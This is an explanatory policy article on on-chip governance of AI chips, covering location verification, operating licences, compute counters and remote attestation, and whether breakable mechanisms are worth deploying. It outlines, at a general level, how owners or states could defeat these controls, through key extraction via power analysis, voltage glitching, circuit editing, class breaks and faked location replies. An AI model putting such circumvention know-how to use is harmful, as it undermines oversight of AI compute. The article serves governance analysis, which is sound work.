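# Whether hardware governance must be unbreakable to be worth deploying

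## What governance mechanisms on AI chips do, and what it means to break one

Hardware governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means using features of computer chips to check or enforce rules about AI. An AI chip is a specialised processor, usually in a data center, that companies and governments use to train or run AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company NVIDIA. Researchers and legislators have proposed on-chip mechanisms that would report where a chip is, record how much it computes, or stop it once a permission runs out. These mechanisms would be built into the chip itself, the enclosure around it, or its firmware, which is the low-level code that runs inside a chip and normally carries its maker's signature.

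Governance mechanisms on AI chips have to work while the buyer has physical control of the chips. Suppose an American firm sells a thousand chips to a data center operator abroad on condition that they stay in that country. The operator will have them for perhaps three years. If it decides to break the condition, its engineers can open one chip after another, ruining some, until they find a method that works, and the seller won't see them do it. With enough skill, money and time, they will probably succeed. Researchers and officials disagree about whether the mechanism is still worth building in.

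American export controls made the disagreement practical. The US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. But *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that the department's officials cannot reliably tell who holds a chip after export. In one case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Chinese demand persists, and C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade, found restricted NVIDIA chips still reaching the country through university purchases and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

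### How the mechanisms work

Location verification uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A regulator, or a company acting for one, runs servers at known places, called landmarks. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip signs with a secret key that no other chip holds and sends back. The landmark checks the signature and notes how long the exchange took. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond through air and about 200 km through optical fibre, so each millisecond of the round trip adds at most 150 km to the chip's possible distance, or 100 km if the signal travels over fibre. A correct reply that reaches a landmark in Singapore after 5 milliseconds must therefore come from within 750 km, which rules out mainland China. Each landmark's measurement places the chip within a circle, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap.

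The owner of a diverted chip can delay its reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a delay only widens the circle of places where the chip could be, and that a regulator can assume the worst about any chip whose measurements fail to exclude a forbidden place. The conversion from time to distance is easier to exploit. Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so the strict physical limit can give circles too wide to be useful, and many schemes use typical delays instead. A chip on an unusually direct line then appears closer to the landmark than it is. More landmarks and repeated measurements make that deception harder to keep up.

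*Location Verification for AI Chips*, written by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found timing schemes the most promising way to verify a chip's location. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites their estimate that several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also preferred timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads, though it called the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

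Location verification only produces a report that someone must act on, whereas an operating licence stops the chip automatically unless someone renews it. The licence is a short digital message that the provider, perhaps the chip's maker or a regulator, signs with a secret key. It has a serial number, identifies one chip and permits a set amount of work, such as a number of clock cycles. The chip can check the signature offline because it holds the matching public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. A meter counts down the allowance, and when it reaches zero, the chip's performance is throttled. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed GPU falls to 1% of its performance. Intel already sells similar licences for commercial reasons under the name Intel On Demand, which unlock functions on processors the customer has already bought.

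In the licence message, the signature stops owners from forging licences, the serial number stops them from reusing an old one, and the chip's identity stops them from sharing one licence among many chips. These checks don't protect the meter or the throttle, which O'Gara and colleagues also expect attackers to target.

Some AI rules apply only above a certain amount of computation, and a meter on the chip could help enforce them. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and regulators rely on developers' own figures. A meter would count operations, clock cycles or data transfers, and the chip would sign the total with its own key so that a regulator could tell which chip it came from. Ansari reports that NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data center GPU, already has counters for many of these quantities, though they were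 built for debugging and firmware can access them. The researcher James Petrie has instead designed dedicated security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Ten thousand of them would take up less than half a percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. A low total on one chip doesn't show that the training run was small, because an owner can spread a large run over several sites and report only some of them.

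In remote attestation, a chip sends a distant party a cryptographically signed report of what firmware or software it runs. At the factory, the maker burns a secret key into the chip. At start-up, the chip loads only firmware that bears the maker's signature, a check called secure boot, and computes digital fingerprints of the firmware and settings it has loaded. It signs these and sends them to a verifier, which compares them with a list of known good values. NVIDIA runs such a service for its GPUs and combines the GPU's report with one from the server's main processor because, as Intel explains, a GPU alone is not a complete trusted environment. The other mechanisms also need attestation, because a location reply or a computation total is only as reliable as the firmware that produced it. NVIDIA describes the exchange as typically a one-time event at start-up, so other safeguards are needed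 to catch later interference.

### Where the mechanisms reside

Where a mechanism sits determines how quickly it can spread and how easily an owner can remove it. Software on the server can reach chips that customers already own, but the owner administers the server and can delete the software. Firmware is harder to replace because the chip rejects code without the maker's signature. Nobody can rewrite silicon after manufacture, which makes it the right place for secret keys but also means that new silicon features arrive slowly. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of technical work to add adequate hardware security, and Ansari cites an estimate of a further four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

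Designs also differ in how they arrange the parts. Petrie's would spread thousands of blocks across the chip, each able to halt the piece of logic it controls. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of them, but every block is exposed on the chip's surface. FlexHEG, another design by Petrie and colleagues, puts one "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, where it monitors the instructions and data going in and out. One enclosure is easier to harden, but a single failure there would defeat the whole mechanism.

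Ansari rates proposals on a scale from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative", and rates none of the four mechanisms "currently deployable".

| Mechanism | What an outside party gets | Where it resides | Readiness as rated by Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | An upper limit on the chip's distance from known servers | Software on the server, with a key in silicon | Near-term in software; R&D for strong tamper resistance |
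| Operating licence | Control over whether the chip keeps running | Firmware and silicon, possibly an enclosure | Requires R&D |
| Counting computation | A signed total of work done | Counters in silicon, which firmware reads | Requires R&D |
| Remote attestation | The identity of the firmware and settings | Key in silicon, checks in firmware and in the server's main processor | Near-term on existing features; R&D for resistance to states |

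### Grades of physical protection

O'Gara and colleagues give working definitions for grades of protection against physical interference. Tamper-resistant measures make interference too expensive for some attackers, but not for all the relevant ones. Tamper-evident measures do not prevent interference, but they let an inspector notice it quickly and cheaply. Tamper-responsive measures make the device erase its keys or disable itself when its sensors register an intrusion. O'Gara and colleagues reserve the word tamper-proof for protection that no relevant attacker has the ability and money to overcome. Whether a chip is unbreakable therefore depends on which attackers are considered relevant.

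Tamper-evident hardware is of little use unless someone inspects it in person, and CNAS suggests it could be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. Tamper-responsive hardware needs power for its sensors, so a chip in a shipping crate may have no protection unless it carries a battery. One solution is an enclosure whose manufacturing irregularities generate the cryptographic key, so opening it destroys the key even when the power is off.

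Self-disabling hardware also sometimes disables itself by mistake. If one chip in a thousand did so each year, a cluster of 100,000 would lose a hundred chips a year. Heat is another obstacle, because AI chips draw hundreds of watts each, and an enclosure has to let that heat out while keeping tools from getting in. Much of the existing research concerns smart cards and other small, low-power devices, which don't have this problem.

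### Defeating, avoiding and faking

"Breaking" hardware governance can mean different things. An owner defeats a mechanism when it is still on the chip but no longer restrains it, for instance when the chip runs at full speed without a licence. They avoid a mechanism by using chips that never had it. They fake its reports when it appears to work but the regulator receives false information.

Physical strength does nothing against avoidance, because even a perfectly tamper-proof chip places no limit on older chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older chips would go on running for years with limited or no guarantees after a design like FlexHEG was introduced, and that every month of delay adds to their number. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) base their analysis of international AI agreements on the distinction between chips that escape a control regime,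 new chips that never enter it, and existing chips that stay hidden. Across eight published proposals, they found that escape received more attention than the other two problems.

A regulator who gets no reply from a chip knows to investigate, but a faked reply gives no reason to. Location verification is particularly vulnerable to faking because the timing of a reply locates whichever device holds the key. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could potentially extract its key and use it to answer from another machine. They propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. Their tests were small, though, and the method may still confuse chips in a fleet of a million.

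### One chip or all of them

The cost of the first successful attack on a chip can mislead, because attacking the next chip may take just as much work or almost none. Suppose a thousand hotels use the same model of electronic lock. A burglar who drills out one lock gets into one room and has to drill again at the next door. But if someone finds a design flaw that lets a cheap gadget open the lock, every room in all the hotels is exposed. Drilling is like a per-chip attack, which needs fresh work on each device. Exploiting the design flaw is like a class break, in which a single flaw, once found, defeats every device of the same design at little extra cost.

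The total cost of an attack on AI chips is the cost of developing the method plus the cost per chip times the number of chips. Suppose the method takes a week of skilled labour per chip. Someone who wants ten chips can manage that easily, but 10,000 chips would take about 200 working years, and some chips would be ruined along the way. Under a class break, the cost per chip is close to zero, so attacking 10,000 chips costs little more than attacking ten.

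Designers can make it more expensive to attack many chips. If every chip has its own key, extracting one key compromises only that chip. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest varying the design from chip to chip where performance allows, so that a flaw in one variant doesn't affect the others. They also note that new generations of AI chips appear about every two years, so attackers must start again if the makers have fixed the old flaws.

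### What commercial chips have now

Much of the technology already exists, because customers wanted it for other purposes. Apple uses on-chip security to keep unauthorized applications off iPhones, and Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. NVIDIA's H100 has keys fused in during manufacturing, secure boot, remote attestation and performance counters.

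NVIDIA has also moved partly into governance. In 2025 it announced an opt-in monitoring tool for data center operators, since named Fleet Intelligence. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reported that the company could infer which country a chip is in from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. Customers run a software agent on their machines, which NVIDIA has released as open source so that they can inspect it. The agent's attestation feature works only on Blackwell and newer GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* notes. GPUs from the older Hopper generation, including the H100, run the agent without attestation.

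On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require the tool for "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, outside the United States. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time, and NVIDIA said the number was growing. 100,000 is roughly half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that the research group Epoch AI has counted worldwide, a figure Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

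Congress may go further by passing the Chip Security Act, which negotiators may fold into the annual defence act. The bill would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps verify whether someone has diverted them. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes a definition broad enough to include software, firmware, hardware and periodic on-site audits, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. The drafters do not intend to require an operating licence. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch.

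The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that of course they could implement the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA put nothing in writing, and Foster's account concerns whether the company can build the feature. It doesn't address how long the feature would hold out against a hostile owner.

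Existing chip security features offer limited protection against a chip's own user, because makers built them mainly to protect that user from outsiders such as thieves, hackers and other customers of the same cloud. Under hardware governance, the user is the possible attacker. According to CNAS, makers do not typically design the commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, such as a government that has bought or smuggled the chips.

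There are three views on what to do with mechanisms that can be broken. Supporters of early deployment argue that such mechanisms still make evasion costlier, slower and easier to detect. Ansari, for example, who sorts adversaries into commercial, non-state and state tiers, asks for tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof hardware. Sceptics reply that the highest-stakes cases involve determined states, and that a government should not rely on anything such a state can break. Others would set the required strength according to who is bound and what is promised, so a reporting duty on a cloud company would need a much weaker mechanism than a treaty between military rivals. CNAS's 2024 study of on-chip governance already pointed towards this approach by distinguishing minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, based on how much an attacker will spend and whether it minds being caught.

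## The case for deploying mechanisms that can be broken

Supporters of early deployment compare a breakable mechanism with no mechanism, because nearly all AI chips in use today have none. *The Open-Weight Paradox* states, "No governance mechanism is invulnerable", and concludes that a mechanism is worth having if it makes evasion meaningfully costlier and more complicated than it is now. In *Part II*, the technical volume of a study of the FlexHEG design, Petrie and Aarne (2025) want protection strong enough that "the cost of circumvention outweighs the benefits for most actors in most circumstances".

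Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, saying that it never achieved perfect verification but made secret violations more difficult through impromptu inspections. It is a poor precedent, because the convention has no inspection system of its own and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after ratifying it. Ansari's comparison with nuclear inspection is more useful, and Ansari sets a separate standard for each kind of evader.

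### Commercial, non-state and state evaders

Ansari objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property. He sorts evaders into three tiers by what they could realistically do to a chip they possess.

Few commercial actors would open up a chip to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. They are more likely to change the firmware where secure boot is weak, or to rearrange their computations so that monitoring software misclassifies a training run. They might also find an error in the code that validates licences. Ansari thinks signed firmware and secure boot, both of which the H100 already has, can stop these attacks in principle.

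Well-resourced non-state actors can attack the hardware if they work somewhere the authorities leave them alone. Ansari expects them to attack selected chips, not to operate on an industrial scale. With commercial equipment, they can record tiny changes in a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions while it handles a secret key, and work out the key from those changes. They can also use voltage glitching, which disturbs the power supply at the instant the chip checks a signature so that a forged signature passes. Ansari doubts that Petrie's tiny security blocks have room for good defences against both methods.

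Nation-states have the kind of laboratories chipmakers use to find out why a chip failed, where engineers can strip off a chip's packaging, put microscopic probes on its wires, or cut and reroute its circuits with a focused ion beam. Ansari argues that this work does not scale, because editing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a state. He worries more about the supply chain, where a state could compromise an entire production run by slipping a backdoor into the design or the factory's process.

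For commercial and non-state actors, Ansari's standard is that evasion should cost more than compliance. For states, he asks only that an attack leave evidence that someone can find later. Inspectors might see damage, examine cross-sections of sample chips, or notice that the chips on site don't match a registry. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps accounts of declared nuclear material, visits sites, monitors them remotely and takes environmental samples. The agency cannot shut down a reactor remotely and relies on making cheating hard to hide.

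The nuclear comparison covers fewer cases than the standard suggests. Ansari concedes that border detectors can find nuclear material because it is radioactive, while a smuggled chip gives off no such signal. He also notes that the IAEA works with the consent of the states it inspects. A state that has signed a treaty may admit inspectors, but one that obtained its chips through shell companies will not. A backdoor built into a chip at the factory would not show up as damage. Ansari's claim that state attacks don't scale also holds only where each chip must be attacked separately, so it doesn't cover a class break, in which one attack works on every chip of the same design.

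*Beyond Training* (2026), a newer survey, supports the split between ordinary and sophisticated evaders. It examines twenty ways to govern how people run finished models, rather than how they train them, and finds that fifteen build on existing commercial products. But it describes the whole set as "mature where the threat is ordinary and thin where the threat is sophisticated". The case for deploying now is therefore much stronger against companies than against states.

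### Cost, delay and detection

Supporters usually claim several benefits at once. In a December working paper, CNAS (2024) expects well-designed mechanisms to help "detect and deter AI chip smuggling into China". A mechanism can make evasion more expensive, slower or easier to detect, and it can do any one of these without the other two, so the benefits are easier to judge separately.

Making a mechanism more expensive to break can deter people who evade the rules for profit, even if inspectors never find them. Suppose a smuggler can buy a chip for $30,000 and sell it in a restricted country for $40,000. If unlocking it costs $12,000 in skilled labour and ruined parts, the smuggler loses $2,000 on every sale and gives up the trade. A buyer willing to pay $100,000 per chip is harder to stop, but the added cost still reduces how many chips that buyer can get for the same budget.

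Delay is useful even against an evader who can afford anything and never gets caught, because AI chips lose their value quickly. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI estimate that the total computing power of installed NVIDIA chips grows about 2.3 times a year. At that rate, a smuggled cluster that makes up 1% of the total on arrival would make up only about 0.4% if its engineers needed a year to unlock it.

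A more expensive attack doesn't always take longer. Bribing someone for the chipmaker's signing key might cost millions of dollars, but the key could be used in an afternoon. Two modestly paid engineers might spend a year looking for a firmware flaw.

A tamper-evident seal provides little beyond detection. Anyone can cut it in a minute, and its whole effect comes from what happens after an inspector notices, such as a fine or the loss of an export licence. It works best against large-scale cheating. If an operator has tampered with 100 of its 1,000 chips and an inspector examines 20 at random, the inspector has about an 88% chance of finding at least one altered chip, provided that tampering always leaves a visible mark. If the operator has altered only ten, the chance is about 18%. The inspector also has to arrive without much warning. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for allowing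 "periodic" audits, since an operator who knows the date can move the evidence.

Employees can expose cheating too. Petrie and Aarne expect a company to confide in only a few trusted people, because any of them might become a whistleblower. That would limit how many chips the company could alter. But the fear of exposure doesn't always keep the group small. Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which they give as an example, involved dozens of employees.

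Detection does not restrain an overt adversary, a party willing to break the rules openly. Only delay and added expense can hinder such a party, so a mechanism designed solely to leave evidence gives no protection against a state that has decided to abandon an agreement.

### The staged rollout

In their 2024 CNAS study of on-chip governance, Aarne, Fist and Withers propose introducing mechanisms in stages. First, chipmakers would use a firmware update to put a simple operating licence on exported chips, linked to the terms of the export licence. Next, they would make the chips tamper-evident and rely on occasional inspections. Later generations would move towards full tamper-proofing, reducing the need for inspections.

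Petrie proposed a similar sequence for his own designs. His *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a firmware off-switch as the fastest to deploy, since it uses security hardware that chips already have, and the thousands of security blocks as a much more secure design for upcoming chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also acknowledges that early versions of FlexHEG "may need to compromise on security". Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, consider staggered compliance dates, because exporters could start timing-based location checks with little delay while other mechanisms may need years of research.

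The CNAS plan also includes ways to find out when a mechanism is ready for a harder setting. The Commerce Department would grant export licences for different countries according to the security features on the chip. The Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency would pay people to find flaws, and a public prize for breaking the security features of today's chips could start right away. A security module on each chip would prevent the chip from running on outdated firmware, so owners would have to install each fix.

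Aarne, Fist and Withers also write that on-chip mechanisms are useful only insofar as they work reliably while adversaries are trying to get round them, and that existing technology needs hardening before anyone relies on it for export control. Their plan is consistent with this because they separate installing a mechanism from relying on it. They describe the early firmware licence as an extra precaution for exports that are already planned to places with a high risk of diversion. Because those chips will be exported anyway, the exporting government is no worse off if the licence fails than it would have been without it.

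The comparison with having no mechanism favours deployment only if the mechanism doesn't increase exports. CNAS also suggests that the Commerce Department promise chip firms better access to export markets in return for security features. For example, the department could stop presuming that it will refuse licences for lower-risk customers in China. Chips sold under such a promise would not otherwise have left the country, so a mechanism that the buyer can break has a real downside.

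### What waiting costs

Waiting for hardened chips means more unprotected chips are sold in the meantime, and those take years to displace. Petrie and Aarne estimate that integrated FlexHEG hardware would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development, counting from the day a manufacturer starts serious work. They allow one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading chip designs, a rough estimate because NVIDIA doesn't publish its engineering schedules. The other 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on Epoch AI's data, are for the previous generation to stop being useful at the frontier.

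Older chips lose importance mainly because newer ones outnumber and outperform them. If installed computing power keeps growing 2.3 times a year and every new chip has the mechanism, chips without it fall to a tenth of the total in about 2.8 years, even if nobody scraps any. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, the same fall would take about 5.7 years. Petrie and Aarne also warn that slower growth would lengthen their estimate.

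Adding the four years for adoption that Ansari cites to the CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years for hardening gives a total of five and a half to eight years. The agreement with Petrie and Aarne is weaker evidence than it looks, because Aarne co-wrote both studies. The hardening estimate may also be too low for full tamper-proofing. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, a forecasting essay on LessWrong, cites the CNAS report for an estimate of four to eight years for that level of protection. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless the shorter one describes protection that stops short of tamper-proof.

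The essay also estimates how much time staging would save. Fully tamper-proof chips could be in wide use six to twelve years after early 2026, while tamper-evident parts fitted to existing chips, with occasional inspections, could be in place within three to eight. Both estimates assume ample money and the chipmakers' cooperation, neither of which the essay expects soon. The ranges overlap, so staging could save anything from several years to no time at all.

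Ansari adds that the lost years might not be recoverable. A handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips, so a few governments could require a mechanism on almost every new one. That leverage will shrink as other countries learn to make advanced chips and developers learn to train models across scattered sites. The opportunity closes around 2032 in his pessimistic scenario and around 2036 in his optimistic one. A programme that started at the beginning of 2027 and took five and a half to eight years would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035, missing the earlier date even if everything went well. Ansari chose the two dates as scenarios and did not derive them from a model, so they only illustrate the risk.

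In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that FlexHEG would probably need to be deployed at scale by 2027 or sooner, because companies were planning enormous data centers for 2025 to 2030 and might keep using that hardware to develop AI afterwards. A year later, Ansari reported that nobody had fabricated FlexHEG or the embedded off-switch, or tested either against physical attack.

The drawbacks of waiting are a better argument for installing mechanisms early than for using them early. CNAS points out that once the security features are on the most powerful chips, governments "need not" use them immediately. A secret key or a protected counter has to be in the silicon when the chip leaves the factory, but a government can decide years later what rule to enforce with it.

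### Whether "raising costs" can be tested

Critics can fairly complain that "raising costs" is too vague to be wrong. Almost any obstacle raises costs a little, and if an evader succeeds, a supporter can always reply that evasion would have cost less without the obstacle. Petrie and Aarne's own test is that violations be "sufficiently difficult and detectable" to change a violator's calculation, but they don't specify how much is sufficient. Ansari at least offers a benchmark, the cost of compliance, but he gives no dollar figure for evasion in any of his tiers.

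A claim that a mechanism is hard to break becomes testable when it specifies the attacker, the budget, the number of chips and the time allowed. For example, the claim might be that a team with $1 million cannot restore 1,000 locked chips to full speed within six months without leaving marks that an inspector would find. A government could test this by hiring such a team. If the team succeeded with half the money, the claim would be false, and the government would know roughly by how much. Specifying these limits also separates cost, delay and detection, because the team might stay within the budget but miss the deadline, or meet both limits but leave marks on every chip.

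Parts of such a test already exist. The US government certifies the physical security of cryptographic devices under the FIPS 140 standard. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers broke an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think a similar certification could cover the processor that guards an AI chip, but they don't know how well even the top-rated devices would withstand attacks by a state.

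The prize that CNAS proposes would measure the cost of unlocking a chip more directly. If $1 million went unclaimed for a year, either the people willing to enter couldn't unlock the chip or they could sell the method for more elsewhere. A state's laboratory would not enter, so a government would learn about companies and smugglers, the evaders for whom Ansari's standard is a matter of price, but very little about its military rivals.

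This vagueness can be fixed, but supporters have mostly not yet done so. Until a government publishes thresholds of this kind, "it raises the cost" is a reason to run the experiment but not yet a finding about any particular chip.

### Whether a weak first version would stay weak

A weak first version could also discourage a better one. Legislators may consider the problem solved, and chipmakers that have met the rule have little reason to exceed it. Ansari himself warns that policies which ignore attackers can "create a false sense of security that delays the development of more robust alternatives".

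Some mistakes in hardware are permanent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that on-chip mechanisms will probably have irreparable design flaws that let owners get around them, unless there is a major effort to prevent this, possibly including replacing millions of insecure chips. Complicated mechanisms and those whose rules change are most at risk. Because the same chip does the AI work and enforces the rules on it, improving the security can mean delaying or redesigning the whole product. One hardware security expert interviewed for the study said it was "very difficult" to persuade chipmakers to give up performance for security.

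The CNAS plan calls for forced updates, which can repair firmware flaws in chips that owners already have. Updates cannot repair a flaw in the parts that check them. If the signature check is unsound in the silicon, an attacker can load altered firmware and ignore every later repair, and that generation of chips will stay vulnerable. A first version can therefore have crude rules and a simple meter, but its boot process must be designed carefully. New generations arrive about every two years, so even a bad flaw in silicon need not be repeated for long if somebody requires the next design to fix it.

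That requirement has to come from the law or from the market, and the pending American bill is ambiguous about it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's version of March 2026, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department a year to require security mechanisms using techniques "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". Read literally, those words set the first standard at whatever is possible on the day the president signs the bill. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a second stage in which the government could require stronger measures, such as anti-tamper features or throttling, within two years if it judged them appropriate. But that stage is optional, and Rehman notes that some deadlines grew longer between the bill's first version in May 2025 and the committee's text.

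Congress may settle the matter soon. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence act. Newsroom America had listed the Chip Security Act as one of three bills under consideration for the defence act.

CNAS's proposal to tie export permissions to security features would give chipmakers a commercial reason to improve security, since they could sell better-protected chips in more countries. It would also give them a reason to lobby for an easy test, so the incentive depends on how rigorous the test is. Although Ansari argues for deployment, he advises legislators to fund research on the mechanisms that still need it and not to pass laws that assume the research will succeed, because an unenforceable mandate damages the regulator's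 credibility. A law that followed his advice could require location checks early, set a date for reviewing the standard, and require tamper evidence only after someone had built it and a hired team had tried to defeat it.

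## The case that a mechanism states can break should not be relied on

The CNAS plan distinguishes installing a mechanism from relying on it, and sceptics worry mostly about reliance. Suppose two rival governments agree that neither will train an AI system above a certain size, and that the chips in both countries will enforce the limit. Each government holds back its own projects because it trusts the chips in the other's data centers. If one of them can remove the limit, the other could fall behind and never catch up.

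*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the FlexHEG design, argues that rules on AI will hold only if governments can assure everyone that no serious competitor can break them. Otherwise, developers and states will keep worrying about who can release more powerful systems sooner. Ordinary law punishes violators afterwards, but punishment may be pointless after an AI catastrophe. The memo therefore asks for high confidence among all the major players that "no player has the technical option of unilaterally violating any such rules".

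This means there must be no technically viable way past the chip's check, even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently ruining the chip. One suggestion is to put nanothermite, which burns extremely hot, inside the enclosure. An attacker might try to cut the power before opening it, so the memo proposes a circuit that needs power to keep the nanothermite from igniting. Losing power would then destroy the chip.

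In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report from the same month, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) add that punishment might also fail because a violation could go so well for the violator that nobody would be left with the power to punish it. They too want chips that withstand tampering by states, but they are uncertain how much security is achievable and say the answer will determine where the chips are suitable.

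The memo sets such a high standard partly because its design is meant to work without chip registries, location tracking or human inspections, so nothing else would catch a violation if the enclosure failed. Later FlexHEG studies accept weaker protection and bring inspections back.

### Rohlf's "near perfect" standard

Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, sets a similar standard for different reasons. He doubts that larger AI models are as dangerous as many people assume, and he was assessing proposals to enforce American export controls, not a treaty. He compares on-chip mechanisms to the digital locks that publishers put on films and music, which also have to work on a device the attacker owns. In his view they "must be near perfect to provide long term value".

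CNAS had cited the iPhone's Secure Enclave, the part of the phone that guards its keys, as a security feature that has largely held up. Rohlf accepts that record but rejects the comparison, because he thinks anyone trying to get round export controls will spend far more than people spend on jailbreaking iPhones. He argues that designers should therefore assume an adversary will find and exploit any flaw. He expects a state to extract the firmware and search it for errors, and also to target the source code and the devices of the engineers who wrote it. His view of the adversary is a planning assumption, and nobody has yet measured how much effort a state would put into breaking an AI chip.

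Rohlf's standard is less demanding than the words "near perfect" suggest. He wants the cost of an attack to rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. A mechanism would fail that test if the firmware shared by every chip had a memory error, because one exploit would work on all of them. A chip whose unique key can be extracted only with custom equipment might pass, although it would fail the memo's standard because a state could break it.

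He also claims that there is "no protection at all" unless every GPU covered by the export controls has the mechanism, because an adversary will use the others. That goes too far, since an adversary who can use only unprotected chips still has to find enough of them.

### The argument in steps

Together with later work on FlexHEG, these sources provide most of the following argument:

1. Breaking the rule would give a state a very large military or economic advantage.
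2. A state can concentrate a great deal of skilled effort on a few chip designs that it already has in its possession.
3. Once it has defeated one chip, it can defeat the others at little extra cost.
4. It can keep the method secret until using it matters most.
5. So the mechanism may fail suddenly and everywhere, just when other governments depend on it.
6. So governments should not deploy it.

O'Gara and colleagues argue that the advantage from evading a mechanism could be large. Rohlf describes the effort a state could make, as do Petrie and Aarne, and all three explain how a success could spread, but only for some kinds of flaw. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third volume of the FlexHEG study, describes a state finding a break in secret but not waiting for the best moment to use it, so that part of step 4 is an inference. Step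 5, which joins the four claims, is also an inference. None of these writers draws the conclusion in step 6. The FlexHEG researchers want to build stronger chips, and Rohlf leaves policymakers with a list of open questions.

### How large the prize is

O'Gara and colleagues think AI chips may need unusually reliable protection against tampering, because covertly evading the rules could bring significant economic or military advantages and the evader would be the chip's own user. They also note that on-chip mechanisms might be most valuable where nobody can trust legal remedies. The mechanisms would therefore be most useful where attackers are most motivated. Security components borrowed from today's chips would become much bigger targets.

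How much a state gains by breaking a mechanism depends on the rule the mechanism enforces. Escaping a duty to report chips' locations gives a state the use of some chips, but a state that escapes a limit on the most powerful AI systems while rivals still obey it might gain a lasting lead. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* uses a simple game-theoretic model to estimate when states would keep an agreement on such a limit. The agreement would be stable if a state that broke it had at most a 75% chance of winning the resulting race, the race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and states did not value dominance at much more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

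In a simplified calculation, the existing balance is worth 1, dominance 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0. A state that breaks the agreement with a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and a 75% chance of winning can expect 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is hardly better than staying in. If a secret break raised its chance of winning to 95%, it could expect about 1.28, and cheating would be clearly better than staying in. The values are invented, but the temptation to cheat clearly depends on how much of a head start the break provides.

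Arms control has survived without the memo's guarantee. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never removed the technical option of building a bomb, and it lets members withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The treaty remained useful because one new nuclear state could not overpower all the others. The memo's requirement makes sense if a lead in AI would be more decisive than a new nuclear arsenal, which is possible but has not been shown.

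### How much effort a state can concentrate

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish a state that cheats on a treaty from one that leaves it. A cheating state has to hide its work, though they think it could still involve hundreds of specialists, because its security services already run secret operations. A state that leaves openly could assign thousands of technical experts to breaking the mechanism. It wouldn't have to worry about whistleblowers or broken seals, and it could ruin as many chips as it needed to while learning. If the experts found a flaw in the mechanism's logic, they might be able to exploit it on every chip the state owned. If they found a weakness in the hardware, they could set up a routine for disabling the mechanism one chip at a time.

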